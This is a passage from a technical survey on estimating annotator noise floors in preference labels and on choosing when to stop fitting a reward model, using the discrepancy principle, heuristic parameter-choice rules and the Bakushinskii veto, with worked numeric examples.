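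The identity also assumes that the labels are independent. If annotators confer, or if one person judges a pair twice and remembers the first answer, the labels agree too often and the estimated floor is too low. When the labels come from different people drawn at random from a pool, p is the share of the pool that would prefer A, and differences in taste count as noise.

A further complication is that developers often combine several labels before training. The noise floor must then describe the combined label. If the reward model trains on the average of three labels, the variance is a third as large, and the floor falls from 0.143 to 0.048. Lv and colleagues train on the majority vote, for which the agreement rate doesn't determine the floor. Two invented datasets show why:

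- In a uniform dataset, p is 0.827 for every pair. A majority of three then favors the better answer with probability 0.92, and the floor for majority labels is 0.073.
- In a mixed dataset, all annotators agree on 42.8 percent of pairs, and the other 57.2 percent are coin flips. A majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip, so the floor stays at 0.143.

Both datasets have an agreement rate of 71.4 percent. For a model trained on majority votes, the single-label floor would be right for the mixed dataset but would overstate the noise in the uniform one by a factor of two.

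The same two datasets cast doubt on Lv and colleagues' claim that the agreement rate is a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels. In the mixed dataset, the best possible accuracy does equal the agreement rate, 71.4 percent. But in the uniform dataset, a model that always picked the better answer would match 83 percent of individual labels and 92 percent of majority labels. Their best model, which writes grading criteria for each question, ranked 65.7 percent of held-out pairs correctly, and they conclude that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. The agreement rate alone can't support that conclusion, because the model could be either 6 or 26 points below the best possible accuracy.

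### Why the log-loss floor is harder to pin down

The two invented datasets also have different log-loss floors. The uniform dataset's floor is 0.460 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), which is the entropy at p = 0.827. In the mixed dataset, each coin flip contributes 0.693 nats and the other pairs contribute zero, so the floor is their average, 0.396 nats.

These are the highest and lowest values that an agreement rate of 71.4 percent allows. To see this, let v = (2p − 1)², which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certainty. The variance p(1 − p) equals (1 − v)/4, so the agreement rate fixes the average of v, at 0.428. The entropy can be written as a series in v:

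ln 2 − v/2 − v²/12 − v³/30 − …

Every power of v has a negative coefficient, so entropy is concave in v, and therefore in p(1 − p). For a given average of p(1 − p), mean entropy is highest when all pairs have the same value and lowest when every pair is at one of the two extremes.

Two labels per pair are enough to estimate the average of v, but the next term in the series needs the average of v², which takes four. A third label does not help, because the chance of a unanimous vote depends only on p(1 − p), and about 57 percent of pairs would be unanimous in both datasets. Four labels would distinguish the datasets, because the chance of a two-two split is 6p²(1 − p)², which comes to 12 percent of pairs in the uniform dataset and 21 percent in the mixed one. This agrees with Ahdritz and colleagues' result that the Brier version of their method needs only two labels per item, while the entropy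 version needs more.

The interval is 0.064 nats wide, enough to affect the choice of λ. If a developer sets the target at 0.460 when the true floor is 0.396, the fit stops with 0.064 nats per label still to learn, as if the safety factor τ were 1.16. If the target is 0.396 and the true floor is 0.460, the model can reach the target only by fitting noise. The Brier score avoids this uncertainty, and a developer can measure the residual with it while still training on log loss. But as λ falls, the training log loss can never rise, while the Brier score occasionally might, so the search could find more than one λ at which the score crosses its target.

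With either measure, the floor may be lower than any reward model can reach, because a set of scores cannot reproduce every pattern of preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores fit all three preferences. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, cycles were more common than sampling noise would explain, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that a single score per model generated the votes. But after a rough correction for sampling noise, the best scores were only about 0.0013 bits (0.0009 nats) per vote above the floor. The votes covered many prompts for each pair of models, so this doesn't show how far above the floor a reward model for individual answers would be.

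### The noise scale that comparisons cannot reveal

People also use "noise" for something else, namely how inconsistently a person chooses when the difference in quality is fixed. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this with an annotator noise scale s:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B))/s)

A larger s means less consistent choices. A gap of 1 with s = 1 gives p = 0.73, and so does a gap of 2 with s = 2. The noise floor is 0.197 in both cases, and two labels per pair are enough to estimate it. No number of comparisons can determine s, because multiplying all the scores and s by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged. The standard model sets s to 1, which fixes the unit for the scores.

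Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a different convention in *The Missing Coefficients*. They infer from a user's choices how much weight the user gives to several known qualities of an answer, and they require the weights to sum to one. This fixes the scale and lets them estimate a temperature that plays the role of s. The estimate is meaningful only within that convention, because the temperature would double if the weights had to sum to two.

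The problem remains when the noise varies between answers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the perceived quality of each answer follows a normal distribution with its own mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of preferring A to B is then

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They prove that two changes leave all preference probabilities the same: adding a constant to every mean, and multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. The comparisons can show that one answer provokes more varied reactions than another, but they can't give either standard deviation an absolute size.

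Their remedy is to collect a different kind of label. An anchor label records whether a single answer exceeds a fixed quality threshold, and each answer gets two of them, for a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. In effect this sorts answers into bad, normal and good. The probability of exceeding a threshold t is Φ((r − t)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two probabilities, then

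s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69 percent of judgments place an answer above the low threshold and 31 percent place it above the high one, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so s = 1 and r = 0.5. If the figures are 84 and 16 percent, r is still 0.5 but s falls to 0.5. The distance between the thresholds provides a unit of measurement, which comparisons lack.

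In a simulation, the model with anchors recovered both the means and the variances, while models trained only on comparisons did not. The theory assumes that the same random reactions produce both the anchor labels and the preferences. This assumption is less certain for the real datasets, which mostly lack anchor labels. Fang and colleagues create the missing labels from the scores of another reward model or of a language model acting as judge, and place the thresholds at two quantiles of those scores. The resulting s is in units of the other model's scores, and it may partly reflect how hard those scores are to predict rather than how inconsistent people are.

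Choosing λ by the discrepancy principle doesn't require knowing s, because the residual and the noise floor are both measured on the labels, and multiplying the scores and s by the same factor changes neither. The scale of the rewards matters in the second stage of training, where β balances them against the KL penalty.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing extends the argument to cases in which annotators overlook something. An answer may be fluent but subtly misleading, and an annotator in a hurry may not notice. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring A are

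default + attention × reward gap

The reward gap is the difference the annotator would see after careful thought. Attention multiplies this gap and can vary from pair to pair, and the default covers influences such as answer order or format. Log-odds of 1 could come from a gap of 1 with full attention, from a gap of 4 with attention of 0.25, or from a default of 1 between two equally good answers.

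Comparisons reveal only the sum. Xing proves that if the defaults are unrestricted, any rewards can reproduce any choice probabilities. Even if all defaults are zero, any rewards that rank each compared pair in the observed direction will fit, given suitable attention for each pair. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity.

Annotators may therefore split evenly on a pair because the answers are equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that nobody noticed. In both cases the pair contributes 0.25 to the Brier noise floor. The floor correctly describes how unpredictable the labels are, but a model that fits the labels down to the floor will still score the flawed answer as highly as the sound one. If a misleading answer fools every annotator, they agree perfectly and the noise floor is zero, even though their labels are wrong.

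Partial attention also increases the number of labels needed. Suppose a developer wants to identify the better of two answers with at most a 5 percent chance of error, and attention times the gap is 0.1. Xing's lower bound is then 324 labels. If attention falls by half, the bound rises to about 1,300.

Separating the gap from attention requires information beyond the labels, as does separating r from s. Xing illustrates this with an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap and could measure how strongly each person responded to it. The steepness of this response ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. For a gap of one step, the least sensitive participant would choose correctly about 61 percent of the time and the most sensitive about 94 percent.

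People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. But judging angles is much simpler than comparing two long answers, where a slow response may only mean that the answers took a while to read. Xing notes that annotation platforms typically record decision times already and could release them with the labels.

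## If the noise level is known, when should fitting stop?

A developer who has estimated the noise floor from repeated labels can use Morozov's discrepancy principle to decide when to stop fitting a reward model. No published work appears to have done this, so the procedure below is an adaptation, not an established method.

1. Estimate the Brier noise floor F for the kind of label the model trains on, and choose a safety factor τ of 1 or slightly more. The target is τ²F, because τ multiplies the length of the residual and the Brier score is a squared length.
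2. Start with a very large λ, or an untrained model, so that every prediction is close to 0.5 and the Brier score is close to 0.25.
3. Reduce λ by a fixed factor and refit, or train for another fixed number of steps.
4. Compute the Brier score on the training labels. Stop at the first fit that reaches the target, or at a preset limit if none does.

In the comparisons of research reports, experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, so F is 0.143. With τ = 1, training would continue until the score fell from 0.25 to 0.143.

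The score in step 4 has to come from labels the model has already trained on. Training software usually displays a running average of the loss on each new batch. During the first pass through the data, those labels are new to the model, so the average measures prediction rather than fit, and its expected value never falls below the floor. Many developers train for only one pass, so they would need to score a sample of the earlier pairs again.

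For the hundred pairs with a true gap of 1 and one label each, the noise floor is 0.197. The training Brier score reaches that floor when the fitted gap in the label's direction is 0.23. The best gap was 0.43, so the rule stops too soon, but this raises the expected log loss on a fresh label only slightly, from 0.670 to 0.675. With no training, the expected loss is 0.693.

### Why a residual equal to the noise is a sensible target

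Signal that the model has not yet learned raises the training residual relative to the noise floor, and noise that the model has already fit lowers the residual. The two effects cancel when the residual equals the floor.

*Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (Celisse and Wahl, 2020) makes this precise for kernel methods, which predict a label from the labels of similar examples and use a fixed formula for similarity. The analysis assumes squared loss and noise with the same known variance σ² for every example. Let b² be the squared bias, and let v be σ² times the effective number of directions the model has fitted, divided by the number of labels. The expected squared residual per label is then σ² + b² minus an amount between v and 2v. When it equals σ², b² is between v and 2v.

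As training continues, b² falls and v rises, so this point is close to where the two cross. Stopping there gives an expected error of at most three times the smallest value of b² + v at any stopping time. In the hundred-pair example, the predictions have moved 11 percent of the way from 0.5 to the labels when the rule stops training, so v is 11 percent of 0.197, or 0.022, and b² is 0.042.

A developer sees the actual residual and not its expected value, and the difference between them adds to the error. Celisse and Wahl prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5e^(−u) for any u above 1, the error on the training examples is at most a constant times

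(smallest expected error at any stopping time) + σ²√(u/n) + σ²u/n

where n is the number of labels. The bound needs no assumption about how smooth the true function is, though it does assume that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fall off regularly. With σ² = 0.143 and 10,000 labels, σ²/√n is 0.0014.

They also explain that the σ²/√n term cannot be improved. It does no harm in hard problems, where even the best stopping time gives an error that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. There the rule attains the best known rates even when the problem's difficulty is unknown. In easy problems the best error is smaller than σ²/√n, and random variation in the residual typically makes the rule stop too late. Celisse and Wahl call the plain rule "useless when estimating smooth functions" and recommend smoothing the residuals first, which gives less weight to the directions that the data barely determine.

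Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, find a similar limit for linear problems with Gaussian noise. Suppose the data have D components, each with an independent error of standard deviation ε. They recommend stopping when the squared residual falls to Dε², and their guarantee still holds if this threshold is off by about √D × ε². But the guarantee covers only stopping times late enough that the fit has absorbed about √D × ε² of noise in total. With 10,000 components, such a fit uses at least about 100 directions.

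If 10,000 labels could teach a reward model little more than a few dozen broad tendencies, the best stopping time could come before this point, and the rule might stop fitting too late. Nobody seems to have measured how many effective directions a reward model uses at its best stopping time.

*EarlyStopping* (Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such rules, describes a two-step remedy. The discrepancy principle is used to set how far to train, preferably stopping too late rather than too early, and the Akaike information criterion is then used to choose the best fit produced along the way. This criterion penalizes each fit for the noise that its fitted directions let in. A developer could save reward models at intervals and choose among them the same way, but a neural network has no simple count of fitted directions, so the penalty would be hard to calculate.

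### Training on a few labels at a time

The results so far concern methods that use all the data at every step. Developers train reward models by stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses only a small batch of labels. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, analyze the extreme case of one randomly chosen measurement per step. The problem is linear, the step size is constant, and the noise can be any vector no longer than δ. Training stops at the first step k for which

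‖Ax_k − y‖ ≤ τδ

They prove that the expected squared error in x is then at most a constant times

δ^(2ν/(ν+1)) × ρ^(2/(ν+1))

where ν is the smoothness of the truth and ρ the size bound in the source condition, and where δ and A are scaled to describe an average measurement. The square root of this expression is the best possible worst-case rate for linear problems, and the rule reaches it without knowing ν or ρ. Earlier work on the discrepancy principle for plain stochastic gradient descent had shown that it stops and that the estimates converge, but had not bounded the error at the stopping point.

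The theorem requires the smoothness ν to be below 1 − 1/b if the squared singular values fall like j^(−b), where j is their position in the list. For b = 2, ν must be below 0.5, so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of less than 5. Full-gradient descent with the same stopping rule has no such limit.

The theorem also requires a larger safety factor:

τ > 1/(1 − g), with g at most 1/4

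Here g is proportional to the step size and also depends on how unevenly the singular directions are spread over the measurements. The factor is larger because each step fits one measurement, including its noise, and disturbs the predictions for the others. This keeps the expected squared residual above the level that full-gradient descent would reach, by a factor of up to about 1/(1 − g). If the target is below this higher level, the residual reaches it only through a random fluctuation.

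In simulations, Jahn and colleagues used 4,096 measurements and let the model fit only 256 directions, so it could not fit about 94 percent of the noise. Under the theorem's conditions, every run stopped, and the median error was at most 1 percent larger than that of full-gradient descent with the same rule. With τ = 1.01 and g = 1/4, 98 percent of the runs in one design had not stopped when their computing budget ran out. Even with full gradients, stopping by this rule gave an error 1.4 to 1.7 times the best achievable in one design and 1.8 to 5 times in the other, because noise the model could not fit made up most of the target.

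With preference labels, the larger safety factor can give up much of the possible improvement, since even a perfect model has a high Brier score. If that floor is 0.143, a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has a residual only 1.32 times as long as the noise. At g = 1/4, the theorem requires τ to exceed 1.33, so fitting would stop before any training. At g = 1/8, τ must exceed 1.14 and the target Brier score is at least 0.187, which gives up 41 percent of the possible improvement. To give up only 5 percent, g would have to be below about 0.02.

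Jahn and colleagues note that when the noise is random, the safety factor should exceed 1 by only about 1/√n, but the disturbance from single-measurement steps keeps the residual above that level unless the steps are very small. A learning rate that falls during training would reduce the disturbance, but the theorem covers only a constant rate. They add that small batches, which nearly all reward-model training uses, need further study.

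### The distance from these theorems to a reward model

These theorems assume squared loss, whereas reward models minimize log loss, but research on log loss supports stopping early. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that, in linear models with more parameters than examples, stopping gradient descent early gives predicted probabilities that approach the true ones as data accumulate. Running it forever gives an unbounded log loss on new data, even in cases where the model still picks the more likely label. Accurate probabilities matter for a reward model because the policy depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their signs.

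In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) add random label flips, which resemble annotator mistakes. They prove that gradient descent on log loss attains the best possible rate of classification error if it stops at the right time. A linear model that fits every label can need exponentially more examples to do as well. But the stopping time in their theorem depends on facts about the data that a developer doesn't have, and they don't show that a residual test would find it.

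A second gap is that kernel methods and linear models use features chosen in advance, while a neural network changes its features as it trains. Some theory approximates a network in training by a fixed kernel, and Celisse and Wahl's result would be more relevant if that approximation held for a reward model. There is also some evidence that fixed features aren't essential. Ziebell and colleagues report a guarantee by Miftachov and Reiß for regression trees, which use the labels to decide where to split the data. As with the kernel result, the error is close to the error at the best stopping time, apart from some added terms, one of which reflects error in the noise level.

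The noise level also varies from pair to pair. Celisse and Wahl's rule compares the residual with a single σ², and the proof does not cover varying noise. Using the average noise level would still give the right total residual for a perfect model, but the amount of noise the model absorbs would depend on whether it had mostly fitted the close calls or the clear ones.

### How precisely the floor can be known

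Even if all these gaps were closed, the developer would have only an estimate of the floor. With 10,000 pairs that each have two labels, and 71.4 percent agreement, the standard error of the disagreement rate is

√(0.286 × 0.714 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0045

The floor is half the disagreement rate, so its standard error is about 0.0023. This is only 2 percent of the distance from 0.25 to the floor, but a model's excess Brier score is its mean squared error in probability, and the square root of 0.0023 is 0.048. The rule therefore cannot reliably distinguish a perfect model from one whose probabilities are typically off by 5 percentage points.

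| Pairs with two labels | Standard error of the floor | Typical error in probability that it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0071 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.0023 | 0.048 |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |

Halving the hidden error takes sixteen times as many pairs. For comparison, the dataset of research reports has 5,651.

The theorems suggest that a small error in the floor has a limited effect. In the bounds that Ziebell and colleagues collect for linear problems, the error in the threshold is a separate added term. In per-label units, a floor that is wrong by 0.0023 adds some constant multiple of 0.0023 to the bound on the mean squared error in the predictions.

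The training labels also have sampling error, because a particular set can contain more or fewer mistakes than expected. If p is 0.827 for every pair, the Brier score of a perfect model on 10,000 labels has a standard error of 0.0025. When the floor is estimated from a separate set of 10,000 doubly labeled pairs, their combined standard error is about 0.0034.

Training on both labels of the doubly labeled pairs reduces this. An unusually discordant sample then raises the estimated floor and the training score together, and part of the error cancels. For each pair, the difference between a perfect model's score and the estimated floor works out to

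(first label − p) × (second label − p)

This product averages zero and has a standard deviation of p(1 − p). Over 10,000 pairs, its standard error is 0.0014, less than half of 0.0034. A developer who plans to use the rule should therefore collect second labels on the training pairs themselves.

### When no score fits the preferences

The rule also assumes that some set of scores could predict every p correctly. If none can, even the best scores leave a residual above the noise floor, so training down to the floor means fitting noise.

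Suppose that, for each of many prompts, people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.73. By symmetry, the best a reward model can do is give the three answers equal scores. Its Brier score is then 0.25, above the noise floor of 0.197. With one label per pair, about 41 percent of the prompts will have labels that form a cycle, and equal scores fit those labels best. In the other 59 percent, chance has reversed one or two labels, so the three labels form a ranking that the model can fit exactly.

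The training score can therefore fall as low as 0.10, so it reaches the rule's target of 0.197 and fitting stops there. At that point, neighboring answers in each of these accidental rankings are about 0.31 apart. The expected score on fresh labels has risen from 0.250, the untrained model's score, to 0.257, which is slightly worse. Scoring the model on held-out labels would have revealed the rise, which is one argument for cross-validation.

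With thousands of labels on the same three answers, however, three scores cannot fit that much noise, so the training score stays near 0.25 and the rule never stops the fitting. The procedure therefore needs a preset limit. A model too small to represent the preferences can cause the same problem. A larger model would fix that, but it still could not rank answers whose preferences form a cycle.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of misfit with a quantity called triangle-curl. They start from the log-odds of each preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are score gaps, so for any three answers

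log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

The sum on the left is the curl of the triangle. In the cyclic example, each term is 1, so the curl is 3. Triangle-curl is the average squared curl over random prompts and random triples of answers. Wills and colleagues prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when a single score can represent the preferences.

Preferences can have curl without a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with probability 0.73. The ranking is consistent, but the Bradley-Terry model requires the last probability to be 0.88, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. In log-odds, the curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The best-fitting scores give probabilities of 0.66 for the two neighboring pairs and 0.80 for the outer pair, which puts the Brier score about 0.0044 above the floor. That is roughly twice the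 standard error of a floor estimated from 10,000 pairs, so the misfit could noticeably shift the stopping point.

Wills and colleagues also bound how much log loss the misfit costs. Write I for the triangle-curl. The true log-odds are at an average squared distance of I/3 from the nearest set of score gaps. Log loss curves upward with a second derivative of at most 1/4, so missing the true log-odds by d costs at most d²/8. Together these give

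excess log loss of the best scores ≤ I/24

plus a term for how well the model can represent those scores. A large enough network can make the second term as small as one likes, but I/24 stays the same. The paper is about direct preference optimization, but these bounds apply to score functions in general.

If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between a and 1 − a, the excess is also at least a²I/6. In the cyclic example, with the answers drawn at random from A, B and C, I is 2, because many triples repeat an answer and so contribute nothing. The lower bound is then 0.024, the upper bound is 0.083, and the actual excess is 0.074. The bounds are much further apart when some preferences are nearly unanimous. At a = 0.05, the upper bound is a hundred times the lower one.

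A third result also accounts for the error from having finitely many comparisons, but it is too loose to set a target. With 10,000 comparisons, 95 percent confidence and scores limited to between −2 and 2, one of its terms alone is 0.11 nats. At 71.4 percent agreement, the log-loss floor is only 0.23 to 0.30 nats below the loss of a coin flip.

If a developer knew the misfit, they could add it to the floor and stop at that higher target. Wills and colleagues leave building an estimator for triangle-curl to future work. Estimating triangle-curl directly would take repeated labels on all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, which few datasets are likely to have. Their theory also excludes pairs on which everyone agrees, because the log-odds are then infinite.

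Even when preferences don't fit the model, training on enough data still gives a definite result. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing log loss finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Comparing different pairs can therefore change the scores, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

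They also identify a way of collecting data that rules out structural misfit. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, one better than the other, the resulting preferences always follow the Bradley-Terry model. This suits synthetic data in which a strong language model writes the preferred answers and a weak one writes the rejected answers. It doesn't help with human judgments, because the annotator decides which answer is preferred.

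The closest available measurement of the misfit for human judgments is Xing's, about 0.0009 nats per vote in Chatbot Arena. Excess Brier score is at most half the excess log loss, so this misfit adds at most about 0.00045 to the Brier score, a fifth of the floor's standard error with 10,000 pairs. A misfit this small would hardly affect the rule, but the misfit between individual answers to a single prompt could be much larger.

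## What can be done when the noise level is unknown?

When each pair in a dataset has only one label, a developer cannot estimate the noise floor from how often labels disagree. The developer can still choose λ with a rule that uses only the data and the fitted models, but a theorem that Bakushinskii published in the mid-1980s limits the guarantees such a rule can have.

### The Bakushinskii veto

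By the theorem, if a problem is ill-posed, no rule that sets λ from the data alone can make the estimate converge to the truth for every possible noise as the noise vanishes. Clason gives a short proof, which starts by assuming that such a rule exists. R(y) denotes the estimate the rule produces from data y.

1. Let y be the exact measurements of some x. These data are within δ of the exact measurements for every δ, however small, so convergence requires R(y) = x. The rule has to recover the truth perfectly whenever the data happen to be exact.
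2. Let y₁, y₂, … be the exact measurements of other unknowns x₁, x₂, …, and suppose that they approach y. By step 1, R(yₙ) = xₙ. But yₙ is also a noisy measurement of x, with noise of size ‖yₙ − y‖. This noise vanishes, so R(yₙ) must approach x.

Together, these steps imply that xₙ approaches x whenever yₙ approaches y. So the solution depends continuously on the data, and the problem was not ill-posed after all.

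A rule that uses only the data, without the noise level δ, can get the slope of a measured curve wrong. Suppose the data show a ripple 0.001 high with slopes of up to 5. The data could be exact measurements of a rippled curve or noisy measurements of a flat one. The rule gives the same slopes in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Someone who knows that δ is zero can conclude that the ripple is real.

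### Where the veto does not apply

The veto concerns whether a rule converges as the noise vanishes, which is easy to achieve with finitely many unknowns. In the two-unknown example, plain inversion multiplies the noise by at most ten, so it converges even though it is a poor choice at any realistic noise level. The veto therefore doesn't rule out data-only rules for a reward model with finitely many parameters, but it gives no reason to trust them either. Clason adds that such rules necessarily depend on the dimension of the problem.

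The proof also requires the noise to be a possible exact measurement, since yₙ − y is the exact measurement of xₙ − x. Many measurements smooth out the quantity they measure, while random errors are usually rough. Clason notes that a class of popular data-only rules does converge if the noisy data could not be the exact measurements of anything.

Becker (2018), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, asks whether the theorem also applies to random noise, a question Bauer and Reiß had raised while analyzing one data-only rule. The answer depends on which noise distributions are possible. The veto holds if the noise can have any distribution with mean zero and bounded covariance. Under one such distribution, the noise equals a fixed harmful error or its negative with equal probability, so the worst case can still occur.

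The veto does not hold for some fixed distributions, and Becker proves this for Gaussian white noise. In her construction, the measurements lie along a line and the signal changes little from one to the next, so half the average squared difference between neighbors is close to the noise variance. Lepskii's principle can use this estimate in place of the true δ. The calculation resembles the one for two labels on the same pair, with neighboring measurements in place of repeated labels.

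A version of the veto also applies to preference labels, even with finitely many unknowns. Suppose each pair has one label and the model can set the reward gap for each pair freely. In one population, people are evenly split on every pair. In another, people agree unanimously on every pair, and the answer shown first is the better one half the time, at random. Both populations produce random sequences of zeros and ones with the same distribution. The best model for the first population predicts 0.5 for every pair, while the best model for the second reproduces every label, so no rule based only on these labels can be right for both. To tell the populations apart, a developer needs either second labels or features that let the labels on some pairs predict the labels on others.

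### What the heuristic rules minimize

Several of these data-only, or heuristic, rules compute a quantity for each candidate λ and select the λ that makes it smallest.

| Rule | Quantity to minimize |
|---|---|
| Quasi-optimality | Distance between the estimates for two neighboring values of λ |
| Hanke-Raus | Residual / √λ |
| L-curve | Residual × length of the estimate |
| Generalized cross-validation | Residual² / (n − d)², where n is the number of measurements and d the effective number of fitted directions |

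Quasi-optimality relies on the estimate changing quickly with λ when either bias or noise dominates, and more slowly in between. The Hanke-Raus rule is modeled on the bound on amplified noise, δ/(2√λ), with the residual in place of δ. The L-curve rule plots the residual against the length of the estimate on logarithmic axes, which often gives an L shape, and picks the λ at the corner. Generalized cross-validation approximates the error in predicting each measurement from the others, without refitting the model each time.

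In the two-unknown example, all four quantities approach their smallest values as λ approaches zero, so the search needs a lower limit. A common choice is the smallest squared singular value, here 0.01. Searching from 0.01 to 1, quasi-optimality selects λ ≈ 0.04, which gives an error of 0.26, close to the best possible 0.23. The other three rules select 0.01, where the error is 0.35. Two measurements are too few for a fair test, but the example shows that the lower limit can determine which λ a rule selects.

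In *Heuristic parameter choice in Tikhonov method from minimizers of the quasi-optimality function*, Raus and Hämarik (2017) ran a larger comparison on ten standard problems, with six noise levels and 20 noise vectors. They divided each rule's error by the error at the best λ and counted a ratio above 100 as a failure. On nine problems, quasi-optimality's average ratio was between 1.01 and 1.57. On the tenth, a heat-conduction problem, it failed in 66.7 percent of runs. The Hanke-Raus rule never failed, but on most problems its error was about twice that of quasi-optimality because it chose too large a λ. A version of the L-curve rule did best when the noise was large, but it failed in 44 percent of runs on one problem.

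The heat problem has enormous gaps between some of its squared singular values. When λ lies inside such a gap, the estimate barely changes with λ, even if the estimate is poor, so quasi-optimality can select a bad λ. The three-answer preference problem also has a gap, since its nonzero eigenvalues are about 1.5 and 2,000. But their ratio is about 1,300, and quasi-optimality still worked on another test problem with a ratio of 9,219.

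Raus and Hämarik also prove that at least one local minimum of the quasi-optimality function is always a reasonable choice of λ. But the guarantee is loose, since for the range of λ in their tests it allows an error up to about 46 times the smallest combined size of bias and amplified noise. A user who finds several local minima still has to pick one.

These tests are weak evidence about preference labels, which are much noisier. The noise in the tests was at most a tenth of the size of the data. When annotators agree 71.4 percent of the time, the typical error in a label is 0.38, which is larger than the typical difference between the true probabilities and 0.5, 0.33.

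### Looking for patterns in the residuals

Bevilacqua and colleagues' whiteness rule for photon counts also works without a known noise level. It sets the penalty strength so that the residuals are as uncorrelated as possible. If the penalty is too strong, the residuals still contain some of the image, and those at neighboring pixels tend to have the same sign.

Two labels that involve the same answer could serve the purpose that neighboring pixels serve in images, though this is an extrapolation, not a tested method. Suppose an answer wins each of ten comparisons with probability 0.73. If the model predicts 0.5 for all of them, the residuals are positive on average, and the product of two different residuals averages 0.053. The average product is zero if the model predicts the exact probabilities. If the model instead reproduces the observed share of wins, the ten residuals sum to zero,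 which makes the average product −0.02.

A model that has learned nothing fails the whiteness test, although it passed the discrepancy test when the noise floor was calculated from its own predictions. Using the whiteness test to decide when to stop fitting would still mean stopping too early, because the average product reaches zero when the prediction has moved about 48 percent of the way from 0.5 to the observed share, and the most accurate prediction is 73 percent of the way.

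### When the stated noise level is wrong

Sometimes a developer has an estimate of the noise level, δ, but can't be sure it is right. Singh and Sharma (2026) tested this case in *A Noise-Level-Free Parameter-Choice Rule for Iterated Lavrentiev Regularization*. Their method halves the penalty at each step, so choosing when to stop also sets λ. The heuristic rule selects the step with the smallest ratio of residual to penalty, and the discrepancy principle stops when the residual reaches 1.9δ.

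To make the stated noise level δ too small, they generated the data on a finer grid than they used for the reconstruction. In a two-dimensional problem, the stated δ was 10⁻⁸, but the difference between the grids added an error about 120 times larger. The discrepancy principle stopped too late, with an error of 0.051. The heuristic rule stopped at the step with the lowest error, 0.014.

The understated δ explains only part of this difference. When both grids were the same and δ was exact, the discrepancy principle still had an error of 0.031. At δ = 10⁻⁷, its error was 0.091 with the exact δ and 0.097 with the understated one, so nearly all of the error had another cause. Raising the safety factor from 1.9 to 12 reduced the error with the exact δ to 0.021, but nobody could have known in advance to choose 12.

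The heuristic rule also has weaknesses. In one three-dimensional test with an understated δ, its error was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the discrepancy principle. In the two-dimensional problem with exact δ, the rule kept selecting the second step as the noise fell from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, and its error stayed near 0.021 while the best achievable error dropped from 0.016 to 0.0045.

Knowing the correct δ helped when it was combined with a better rule. In a one-dimensional problem with random noise, Singh and Sharma also tried a discrepancy rule that gives less weight to residuals in the well-measured directions. With the exact δ = 10⁻⁵, this rule's error was within 1 percent of the best, while the heuristic rule's error was about twice as large.

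For preference data, a wrong δ gives a wrong noise floor. The hundred-pair example, where the correct floor is 0.197, illustrates how much this matters.

| Floor the developer uses | Fitted gap when training stops | Expected log loss on a fresh label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.682 |
| 0.197 | 0.23 | 0.675 |
| 0.143 | 0.50 | 0.671 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.683 |
| 0.05 | 1.24 | 0.743 |

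A floor of 0.143 gives a slightly better result than the correct one, because the discrepancy principle stops training too early in this example and a lower floor partly corrects this by delaying the stop. The loss rises quickly once the floor is far too low. At 0.05, the trained model predicts worse than an untrained one. Annotators who confer would lower the estimated floor, which makes this kind of error more likely.

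### Measuring the same thing again

Repeated measurements can supply the missing δ. In *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018) average n independent measurements of the same data and estimate the error of the average from their spread:

estimated δ = √(sample variance / n)

They then apply the discrepancy principle with this estimate. As n grows, the result converges to the truth in probability for any noise distribution with mean zero and finite variance. This doesn't contradict the veto, because the spread of the measurements contains information that a single measurement lacks. If the truth has smoothness ν = 1, taking 100 times as many measurements reduces the error by a factor of about 3.2.

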